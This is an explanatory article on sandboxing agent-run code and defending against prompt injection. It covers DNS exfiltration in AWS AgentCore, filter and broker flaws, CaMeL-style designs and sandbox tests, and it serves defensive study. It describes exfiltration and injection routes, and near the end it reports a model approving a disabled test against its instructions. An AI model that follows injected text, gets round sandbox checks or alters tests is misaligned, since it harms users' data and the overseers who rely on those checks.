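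| Permitted services that accept uploads | As a file or message in an attacker's account on that service | Permit specific accounts and operations |
| Returned files | In contents that somebody later shares, or in a formula that contacts a web address | Accept only the expected kinds of file |
| The model's reply | In the address of an image or link | Don't load outside images automatically |

Designers often forget name lookups. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numeric address that a computer needs to connect. A program sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks names up for many programs. The resolver may forward the name to a server that the name's owner controls. The owner can therefore receive whatever information the name contains, even if the program never connects to anything.

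The model's reply usually goes to a person who is allowed to see the data. The data can still leak if the chat window fetches an image whose address in the reply contains the data, as a spreadsheet can with an image formula, or if an agent posts its answers in a public discussion.

### No network

The safest setting blocks all outgoing traffic. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation calls this mode `deny-all` and notes that it also blocks DNS lookups.

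Many tasks can run in a sandbox without a network connection if the host fetches the data. For the finance manager, the host program could download the industry figures with a fixed function and copy them into the sandbox as a file. The script would then have all the data but no way to send it over the network. This is less convenient when each query depends on the result of the previous one.

If code needs extra packages, its sandbox can have network access for a short time. In Vercel's example, trusted commands install packages and download a dataset, and the developer then switches the sandbox to `deny-all` before untrusted code runs. The switch can fail, so the host program should confirm that it took effect. Packages can contain malicious code, so it is safest to add private files after network access is closed.

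An empty allow-list ought to block all network access, but developers should test that it does. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package did not properly restrict the network when a policy listed no permitted domains. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16.

### Named destinations

When code needs a connection, a proxy or firewall can allow traffic to a few named destinations and block the rest. It has to run outside the sandbox. Vercel's firewall, for example, runs on the host, so even code with full control of the microVM can't switch it off.

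Encryption limits what such a filter can check. When the manager's script contacts the data service over HTTPS, the connection goes through these steps:

1. The script looks up the service's name and gets a numeric address.
2. It connects to that address and sends the hostname it wants, without encryption, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI).
3. The firewall compares this hostname with the allow-list and either forwards the connection or drops it.
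4. The script and the server set up encryption. The rest of the exchange is unreadable to the firewall, including the page that the script requests and any data it sends.

In a post on X, cramforce explained why Vercel filters on the hostname in step 2. A filter on name lookups alone misses code that already has the numeric address. A filter on numeric addresses is too coarse, because many sites can share an address. An ordinary web proxy handles only web traffic, and only from programs that are set up to use it.

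The hostname check can be bypassed because a web request repeats the hostname inside its encrypted part, and the two copies can differ. If one server hosts several sites and accepts the mismatch, the request may reach a site that the administrator never permitted. Many providers reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Vercel recommends permitting narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else. The firewall can also decrypt the request and write the permitted hostname into it.

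To decrypt traffic, the firewall poses as the destination and opens a second encrypted connection to the real one. The sandbox must therefore trust a certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that identify websites) that the firewall controls. Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) each create a separate authority for every sandbox, and Cloudflare keeps the authority's private key outside the sandbox. Some programs use their own list of trusted authorities and will refuse the connection unless someone adds the firewall's authority to it. Decryption also exposes the whole request to the firewall's operator, so it makes sense to decrypt only where a rule requires it, as Vercel does.

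If a firewall doesn't decrypt traffic, allowing a domain allows everything the domain offers. A developer may allow a code-hosting site so that a script can download a library, but the script could then also upload data to an attacker's account on that site. Once the firewall decrypts the traffic, it can distinguish downloads from uploads by the request's path and method.

Even then, the rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a rule for certain paths affects only matching requests, and all others go to the permitted domain unchanged. A developer who wants to permit only one path has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. Also, if a policy lists numeric address ranges and no domains, code can look up any domain name, so the DNS channel stays open.

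### Open access

Vercel's default, `allow-all`, gives a sandbox access to the whole public internet, and AWS offers a similar Public mode for AgentCore. Open access is reasonable when the sandbox holds no private data or keys, for example when an assistant compiles a report from public websites.

Even without confidential files, a sandbox with network access carries some risk, because the code can attack other people's computers from the operator's network. It may also reach the operator's internal services, which the operator should block separately. The sandbox becomes dangerous as soon as somebody adds a confidential file, so a service that handles users' files should start with network access turned off.

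### Name lookups in AgentCore

AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a Firecracker microVM. It has Public, Sandbox and VPC modes, and VPC mode connects the code to the customer's private network. AWS advertised Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but the security firm BeyondTrust (2026) found that DNS lookups still reached outside servers. An attacker who influenced the code could use these lookups to receive data and send back commands, even though the microVM itself worked as designed.

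BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it. In December it decided to change the description of Sandbox mode instead. AWS said publicly that the service was working as expected, because code in Sandbox mode needs lookups to reach S3, Amazon's file storage. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

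AWS's explanation justifies allowing DNS lookups for its own storage, but not for every name on the internet, and the April repair roughly followed that distinction. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) classes the case as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

AWS had told customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala describes testing all three modes on 26 April. Sandbox mode now blocked lookups of outside names and, of the destinations tested, connected only to S3. In VPC mode the code had no route to the internet, but it could still look up outside names. After Gebala added a DNS firewall that permitted only Amazon's names, those lookups failed. Gebala did not try to send data out, so the test shows only that a channel was open.

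A customer who followed AWS's advice but skipped the DNS firewall may therefore still have the original problem. AWS's automatic check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, might not reveal it. The check marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode, so by that description it would pass one in VPC mode with unrestricted DNS lookups.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that after the DNS repair, code in Sandbox mode could still read from and write to other organisations' storage through the permitted storage service, S3. Sonrai Security doesn't call this a vulnerability, since AWS intended the code to use S3 and can't know which storage each customer needs. Customers can prevent this by using VPC mode with a policy that names their own buckets (S3's top-level folders). AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode more accurately,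 as providing "limited external network access to AWS services".

### The Vercel Sandbox filter

On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel's network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could pass data to an attacker's server through an approved server. The filter had no forbidden connection to block because the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly.

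AIR said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. Vercel's *Security Bulletins*, which run to 3 November, do not mention the flaw, so it is unclear whether Vercel has fixed it. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule this out.

Until the flaw is fixed, a customer with confidential data can use `deny-all` while the data is in the sandbox, since the flaw depends on an approved destination. The case also weakens the assurance that an allow-list gives, because an administrator who permits a server relies on how that server behaves after it receives the connection, which the administrator usually cannot control.

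### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

If the manager's script kept the data service's key in a file, every program in the sandbox could read it. A stolen key works from any computer, possibly long after the sandbox is gone.

Keys can also leak without an attack. Debian's *CVE-2026-44479* describes a flaw in Vercel's command-line tool. If an agent included a token (a kind of key) in a command that needed a further step, the tool suggested a follow-up command containing the full token. The token could then end up in the agent's transcript and in logs. Vercel fixed this in version 52.0.1.

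A credential broker avoids the problem by adding the key outside the sandbox:

1. The operator stores the key on the host, with a rule that names the destination and the permitted operations.
2. The script sends its request without a key, or with a meaningless placeholder.
3. The broker decrypts the request and checks it against the rule.
4. If the request passes, the broker adds the key and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection.

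Vercel, Cloudflare and Docker all offer brokers of this kind. Cloudflare notes that an operator can also replace a key in one place, and every later request uses the new one.

A credential broker protects API keys only if it checks where each request is going. Docker Sandboxes lets developers install kits, which are packaged configurations for an agent. A kit can name the destinations that should receive a key, and Docker asked developers to approve those destinations and recorded their answers. But according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026), the broker never compared a request's destination with the recorded list. It checked only that the developer had approved something for that service. A later version of an approved kit could therefore send the real key to another server without the developer being asked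 again.

Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Peyton Kennedy, who reported it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, had tested it with a dummy key. The Hacker News knew of no attacks. Two design choices made the flaw worse. Docker's log recorded the connection but not the key the broker had added to it. Stored keys were also global by default, so a thief would have obtained the key every sandbox on the machine used.

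Giving each task its own short-lived key with few permissions limits the damage when a broker fails. The manager's script needs permission to read one set of industry figures for perhaps an hour. By contrast, BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore let code read all the storage buckets and stored secrets in a customer's account. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that AWS has since added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing. A narrower default would protect customers better, because many of them will never read the warning.

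### What a hijacked program can do through a broker

A broker keeps a program from obtaining the key, but the program can still use the key through the broker. If hidden text has shaped the manager's script, the script can send valid requests to an approved service, and the broker will add the key to them. The broker cannot distinguish these requests from ones the manager intended.

The script could download everything the key gives it access to, or use up the company's paid allowance. It could also put confidential revenue figures into a search query, which the data service would receive and probably log. If the service lets customers share saved searches, an attacker might be able to read the query there. A key with broader permissions would allow worse damage. For example, a typical developer's GitHub token can be used to change code in the developer's projects, so a hijacked program could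 alter that code even without access to the token itself.

Short-lived keys don't help much here, because a program can do all this within minutes. Narrow rules help more. Vercel lets customers forward requests to their own program, which can remove sensitive fields, apply different permissions for each user, or refuse an operation. That program could also cap the number of requests and ask a person before allowing anything that is hard to undo.

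### A file transfer without a path check

File transfer into and out of the sandbox also has to be controlled, and the program that does it usually runs on the host with the host's permissions. The Semantic Kernel flaw CVE-2026-25592 was in such a program.

One of the framework's plugins ran an agent's Python code in an isolated sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host copied files into and out of the sandbox. Microsoft explains that in the .NET version, developers had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool for the model. The model could therefore call the function and specify where on the host to save a file, and the function did not check the path.

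An attacker who could inject text into the agent's prompt could use this flaw to place a file of their choice in a folder whose programs Windows starts when the user signs in. At the next sign-in, the file would run outside the sandbox with access to the user's machine. The cloud sandbox contained the running code throughout, but the host copied the result out of it. Unlike CVE-2026-26030, the flaw in the framework's search filter, this one did not require the host to evaluate text from the model as code.

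The upload function had the opposite flaw in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so injected text could lead the agent to copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox. Code there could then read them and send them elsewhere if the sandbox had a network connection.

Microsoft's main repair removed the label, so the model can no longer call the download function, though the developer's own code still can. Microsoft also added a path check for developers who call the function themselves. The check works out the full path before comparing it with an allow-list of folders, because a path that begins in a permitted folder can still lead somewhere else. Microsoft added similar protection for uploads, but developers must switch it on. The flaw affects .NET versions before 1.71.0.

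Removing the label is the stronger measure because the function can then no longer be reached from the prompt. When an agent needs to save files, the host can choose the folder and file name and let the model supply only a short title.

### Checking the files themselves

A file in the right folder can still be harmful. Before copying anything out, the host should check the number and size of the files, because a script could write enough data to fill the disk. It should also check each file's type from its contents, since a script can give a program a name ending in `.png`.

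The host should import every cell of a returned table as a plain value, as Python in Excel does, so that no formula from the script runs outside the sandbox. It also should not unpack archives or overwrite existing files.

Files going into the sandbox need as much care as files coming out, because code can't leak data it never receives. If a script needs only two columns of revenue figures, uploading the whole workbook takes less work but exposes the rest of the data to the script.

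### Settings for the finance manager's script

Suppose that the script has to query the data service itself, and that the service identifies 50 industries by code. The company could use these settings:

| | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Up to 20 requests to read growth figures, each with one of the 50 codes | All other destinations, operations and name lookups |
| Keys | A read-only key for the industry figures, valid for an hour and held by the broker | Any key or login inside the sandbox |
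| Files in | One table with the company's revenue for the years in question | The rest of the workbook |
| Files out | One chart as an image and one table of plain values, each under 5 MB, in a new folder | Formulas, macros, archives and programs |
| Reply | Text | Images from outside addresses |

The firewall has to decrypt requests to the data service so that it can check the operation and the code. It rejects any request that doesn't fit the rule.

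A hijacked script could still send a little information through its choice of industry codes. One choice among 50 carries log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, so 20 requests carry about 113 bits, or 14 bytes, not counting anything their timing reveals. That is enough for one or two revenue figures but not for the financial model, and the information would reach only the data service unless the attacker could read the service's records. If the company can't accept that risk, the host can download the figures for all 50 industries beforehand and run the script with no network access.

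## Keeping untrusted text from choosing what the code does

The settings for the finance manager's script limit what the code can reach, but they don't ensure that it does what the manager wants. Suppose the manager also wants the comparison emailed to Dana, a finance colleague. The company must then permit an email tool, and hidden text in the industry table could lead the agent to send the revenue figures to a stranger without any code leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

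The host could check the recipient of each email, but an ordinary tool call doesn't record whether the address came from the manager or from the table. Several published designs add this record and also keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as `$VAR1`.

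To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it and store it as `$VAR1`. The quarantined model summarises `$VAR1`, and the controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then has the controller display `$VAR2`. Because the privileged model handles only the variable names, instructions in the email never reach it. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only picks from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check the answer and safely pass it to the privileged model.

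Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the protection. A summary could also persuade the user to copy private data to a malicious website.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in 2025. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Malicious text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address when it looks for Bob's. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan is still correct.

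### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. A capability here is a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may see it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works:

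1. The planner, a privileged model, sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing the agent retrieves. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and carries out each operation itself.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model without tools. The program specifies the type of answer, such as a number or an email address.
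4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the labels and allows or refuses the call. The host can ask the user about a refused call.

Untrusted text can therefore change a value in the program, but it cannot add a step. The design can also protect privacy. The quarantined model has an easier task than the planner, so it can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer, which keeps the user's files hidden from the company that hosts the planner.

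### The manager's email

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to compare the company's growth with the industry's and send the result to Dana, whose address is on the industry sheet because the supplier lists her as its contact. The planner might write this program:

```python
revenue = read_range("Model", "B2:F2")
industry = read_sheet("Industry")
rates = quarantined_model("List the growth rates", industry, list[float])
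address = quarantined_model("Find Dana's address", industry, EmailAddress)
comparison = compare_growth(revenue, rates)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Growth comparison", body=comparison)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter attaches these labels:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `revenue` | The company's financial model | The finance team |
| `industry` | The supplier's table (untrusted) | Anyone |
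| `rates` | The supplier's table, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | Anyone |
| `address` | The supplier's table, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | Anyone |
| `comparison` | The financial model and the supplier's table (partly untrusted) | The finance team |
| The subject line | The planner's program (trusted) | Anyone |

Suppose the company has two policies for `send_email`: the recipient's address must come from a trusted source, and the recipient must be allowed to read the body. The first five lines run, but the interpreter blocks the last one because the address came from the supplier's table. It would do so even if the address were Dana's, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The host can then show the manager the address and ask for approval.

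If the manager had typed Dana's address in the request, the call would pass both policies. A hidden instruction to insert an image formula would have no effect, because the planner never read it and the program inserts no formulas.

A company could choose a stricter policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that covers CaMeL's design, gives an example in which the subject and body of an email must be trusted too. It also proves a noninterference theorem. Such theorems guarantee, roughly, that changes to untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted outputs. Under the stricter policy, the interpreter would refuse the manager's email even with a typed address, because the comparison depends on the supplier's figures. A policy strict enough to keep false figures out of the email would therefore also block the task.

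### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent simulated tools for office work, banking, a messaging service and travel. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals. The attacker's instructions appear in the tools' output. Pairing every task with every goal in the same area gives 949 trials.

Zhao and colleagues reproduce CaMeL's published results from 2025 beside their own for LACUNA, the Scala system that checks a model's code before running it. The percentages are the share of user tasks completed:

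| | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | LACUNA, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 63.2% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 56.3% | 81.4% | 55.5% |
| Messaging | 48.6% | 42.9% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| Successful attacks, of 949 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but its usefulness depended heavily on the model. It completed about three-quarters of the travel tasks with o4-mini-high but almost none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are old, so the table is better evidence about the designs than about what a current agent could do.

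A defence can do well on a fixed benchmark and still fail against attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, as summarised in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

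This is a serious problem for any defence that relies on a model recognising an attack. It matters less for CaMeL, because better wording doesn't help an attacker whose text never reaches the planner. The main argument for CaMeL is therefore its design, and the benchmark results are only a check that the implementation works.

### When one agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a coordinating agent passes work to specialists, such as one agent for databases and another for email. Each specialist treats the coordinator's message as its user's request. If that message includes text from a database, the specialist's planner reads untrusted text as a trusted instruction, so the system can fail even when every agent follows CaMeL's rules.

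The fix gives each specialist a trusted message and a separate set of labelled values that the specialist's planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran all 949 trials with each of five models. They left out CaMeL's policies on data, so they tested only the protection of the plan. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials on average without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with the repair. Every attack that succeeded against the separate agents passed from one agent to another in a message. The results support CaMeL's central claim but are not fully independent, because Ilia Shumailov worked on both projects.

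GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of these defences, so the benchmark can no longer show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

They also measured how CaMeL and the repair affected usefulness on 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and the repair by less than one more. Better planners seem to lose less when they can't see the data, but the loss is still large enough to matter to a company choosing a product.

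### Checking the program before it runs

In the manager's example, CaMeL refuses the email only after it has read the workbook and called the quarantined model twice. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can find the problem before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps the program could take, and marks which arguments would come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a program that searches every path through such a map, then looks for violations of rules such as:

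AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the program sends an email. The manager's program breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT returns the offending path to the planner. The planner can then try again, for example by using an address from the company's directory if the policy trusts that source.

These rules can also cover the order of steps, which CaMeL's policies can't easily do because they apply to one call at a time. A security team could require human approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, or require that every incident the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on. CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans in a test, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed most of the rules to be ones CaMeL can't enforce, so the test demonstrates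 the extra features but does not fairly compare overall security.

Some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are available only while the program runs. CaMeLoT can fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo and leaves the rest to CaMeL. It also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

LACUNA checks a program's permissions instead of the origin of its data. For the manager, a developer could give the code only one way to contact anyone, a function that sends email only to Dana. Code that tried to email a stranger would not compile. The model that writes the code is allowed to read untrusted text, so it can adapt its next step to what it finds, which CaMeL's planner can't do.

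With any permission check, injected text can still lead the model to misuse a function it is allowed to call. Zhao and colleagues connect the few successful AgentDojo attacks with this limit.

LACUNA can also protect confidential data from the model's provider. The developer puts the data in a wrapper. Only code without access to files, the network or the screen can work on the contents, and the result stays wrapped. A model on the user's own machine can process the contents, while the hosted model writes the surrounding program without seeing them. These guarantees require a compiler setting called safe mode, which blocks Scala features that could bypass the permission checks.

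### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that users risk approval fatigue. Willison still finds security policies hard to get right after two decades of work on application security, so he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about them.

Policies also interrupt legitimate work. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Asking the user about every blocked call would make approval fatigue more likely.

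Mistakes in policies are harder to notice. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes the policy is correct. One of the reviewed studies tested 1,709 command blocklists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. This is only indirect evidence about CaMeL, whose policies are quite different from blocklists of shell commands, but it shows how often people write security rules that fail.

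Another drawback is that the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to each tool's description, because the planner couldn't look at a result and adjust. This only has to be done once for each tool. A request such as "do what Dana asks in her last email" is a more serious problem, because the necessary steps are in the untrusted text. The planner can't plan those steps without reading the email, and reading it would end the separation between the planner and untrusted text.

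Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face a version of this problem on almost every task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. That is impressive for a planner that never sees the screen, but many users would find it too unreliable.

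A correct program can still produce a bad result from false values. Hidden text could make the quarantined model return growth rates that are too high, and Dana would receive a misleading comparison from a trusted colleague. The host can reject implausible rates or check them against another source, but a small error would probably pass.

False values can also determine which branch a program takes. If the manager's program alerts the board whenever the company falls ten points behind the industry, a false rate can trigger the alert. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested two defences for screen-based agents: comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying structure, and having a separate model check the answer. Attackers could get around both, so important branches need a check that doesn't depend on the untrusted text.

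### Simpler patterns

Many agents don't need all of CaMeL's machinery. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six patterns that follow this principle by giving up some flexibility. The table covers the five that limit what untrusted data can do:

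| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted data can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing about the choice of action |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
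| Dual model | A privileged model handles names while a quarantined model reads the text | The values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading any data, as in CaMeL | The program's values and which branches it takes |

The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's prompt once the agent has turned it into a specific operation such as a database query. This helps when the user is the attacker, a case that CaMeL doesn't address because it trusts the user's request.

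Committing to a plan offers little protection if the permitted tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to finding and moving files. Injected text can't add a new command, but it may influence which files the assistant moves and where.

Their example of a database assistant suits the finance manager better. The model writes a query and some Python to analyse the results. No language model reads the results, so text hidden in the database can't influence one. But this also means the model can't judge whether the results answer the question and try again if they don't. The Python still needs a sandbox, since the user's request could also lead to harmful code.

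The manager's program could work the same way. If the growth rates are always in one column, ordinary code can read them as numbers without the quarantined model. This is safer than CaMeL's approach and uses less compute wherever the data has a known layout. A quarantined model is more useful for emails and reports, where ordinary code can't reliably find the right value.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to judge a whole agent. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

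- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The finance manager's assistant has all three, since it reads the supplier's table, uses confidential revenue figures and sends email. By Meta's reasoning, limiting the email tool to known colleagues would remove the third property, because an attacker could no longer receive the data.

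Meta also lets an agent switch between combinations during a session. For example, an agent could research on the open internet and then permanently disable outside communication before it opens private files. Injected text from the research may still be in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send the files out.

In his post, Willison preferred Meta's rule to his own "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers harmful changes. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the power to change things as "safe", even though an agent with both could be led to do harm without any private data, such as vandalising a public web page.

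Meta partly answers the objection in its text, where it claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection and presents it as a supplement to principles such as least privilege. But the diagram is still misleading for a developer who looks at nothing else. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity, which is much of its appeal.

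The rule also applies to whole sessions, whereas CaMeL tracks individual values. CaMeL can let the manager's assistant use all three abilities and block only the email whose address came from the table. The rule would require either supervision for the entire task or a narrower tool, but a developer can apply it in an afternoon without a special interpreter. It works least well when nobody is available to approve actions, as Meta concedes for agents that run in the background. Meta hopes other models might eventually supervise such agents, but security would then depend on a model's judgement again.

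## Testing a sandbox and watching it in use

A company can configure the finance manager's script exactly as planned and still be wrong about what the script can reach. The settings looked right when an empty allow-list in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package failed to block network access, and when AWS's Sandbox mode let name lookups out although AWS had advertised complete isolation. The practical way to find such mistakes is to run code inside the sandbox that attempts things the sandbox should block.

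### An acceptance test for each layer

An acceptance test is a set of checks that a system must pass before people rely on it. OpenAI's researchers set out what a sandbox for model-written programs should prevent in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A program should not be able to change the host, remain on it afterwards, reach sensitive resources or send data out. Those aims still work as the outline of a test. For the manager's assistant, a tester could try a harmless version of each forbidden action:

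| Layer | What the tester tries | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | A formula that requests a web page, and an expression that calls an unlisted function | The host refuses both before evaluating them |
| Limits | An endless loop, a list that keeps growing and an oversized output file | The host stops each one at its limit, and other users' tasks carry on |
| Host files and keys | A search for a dummy file and a dummy key that the tester has placed on the host | The code finds neither |
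| Network | A name lookup and a web request for an unlisted site that the tester owns | Both fail, and the site's logs show no contact |
| Sessions | A marker file and a background process left behind by one session | The next session finds neither |
| Tool calls | An email to an address taken from an imported table | The host blocks it or asks the manager |

A sandbox that can't run anything would pass all these checks, so the tester also has to confirm that the growth comparison works and that the permitted data service responds. It helps to run the network checks once on a spare machine without the sandbox. If a request fails there too, the test site is probably down, and the failure inside the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox blocked the request.

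Passing a sandbox test shows only that the attempted attacks failed in the configuration tested. The kernel could still have an unknown flaw, or a permitted service could forward data to someone else. An update or a changed network rule can also invalidate the result, so the checks should run automatically after every change.

### SandboxEval

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is a ready-made set of 51 such checks, written in Python, for Linux systems that run model-written code. Nineteen test whether code can get information about the system, its folders and its files, 17 whether it can change files or their permissions, 8 whether it can contact the outside, and 7 whether it can carry out dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

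Running such tests on a badly configured machine could damage it. Rabin and colleagues therefore checked whether the code had permission to change a file, without actually changing it, and used safer substitutes for the most dangerous operations. These substitutes are sensible but give weaker evidence. For instance, permission to write to a folder suggests that code could fill the disk, but a separate limit might still stop it.

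Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, runs untrusted code in gVisor with resource limits and almost no network access. In the tests, it blocked every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation. On an ordinary research laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, as did the forced shutdown.

The most useful finding was an unexpected leak. Code inside the sandbox could read environment variables, which are settings the system passes to a program, and some of these contained keys and network addresses. The code could read the keys without escaping the sandbox because the configuration had put them inside it. The discovery prompted a review of which variables the container needed.

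SandboxEval tests whether code can do something, not whether it should be able to. For example, code in Dyff could read the time zone and write to a temporary folder, both of which are normal. A developer therefore has to decide the expected result of each test beforehand, or a long list of successful accesses will be hard to interpret. The suite also doesn't check for data left over from earlier sessions. Such a test is worth adding because an earlier study, cited by Rabin and colleagues, found that files uploaded in one session of an OpenAI sandbox were accessible from another.

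### How models respond to risky code

Other benchmarks test whether the model refuses to run dangerous code. *RedCode* (2024) gave agents 4,050 prompts that involved running risky code in Docker containers, and 160 that asked for malicious programs. According to Rashidi's summary of the results for 19 models, agents rejected risky operating-system actions more readily than subtly faulty code. Those models are long out of date, but newer results are also mixed.

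*SABER* (2026) tested 13 models as coding agents inside working projects. It recorded 6,015 harmful runs and an overall harmful rate of 73.8%. This rate seems to exclude runs in which the agent abandoned the task or refused without good reason, so the harmful share of all runs would be lower. In some harmful runs, the agent only gave bad advice and changed nothing directly. The rate is still high, and agents commonly caused harm because they misunderstood the task.

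*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that the leading models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they resisted unsafe pressure and reported misconduct. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. When the leading models failed, it was mostly because they judged that breaking a rule would do no harm. In one task, a teammate switched off a faulty software test and asked for approval. Anthropic's Opus model approved the change three times, although its instructions forbade changing the tests.

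These results are compatible, since a model can stand up to a colleague and still misread a project. A model that usually refuses harmful requests reduces the number of attacks that reach the sandbox, but it may break a rule when an exception seems reasonable. The results suggest that the host should enforce such rules itself.

### Attacking the sandbox

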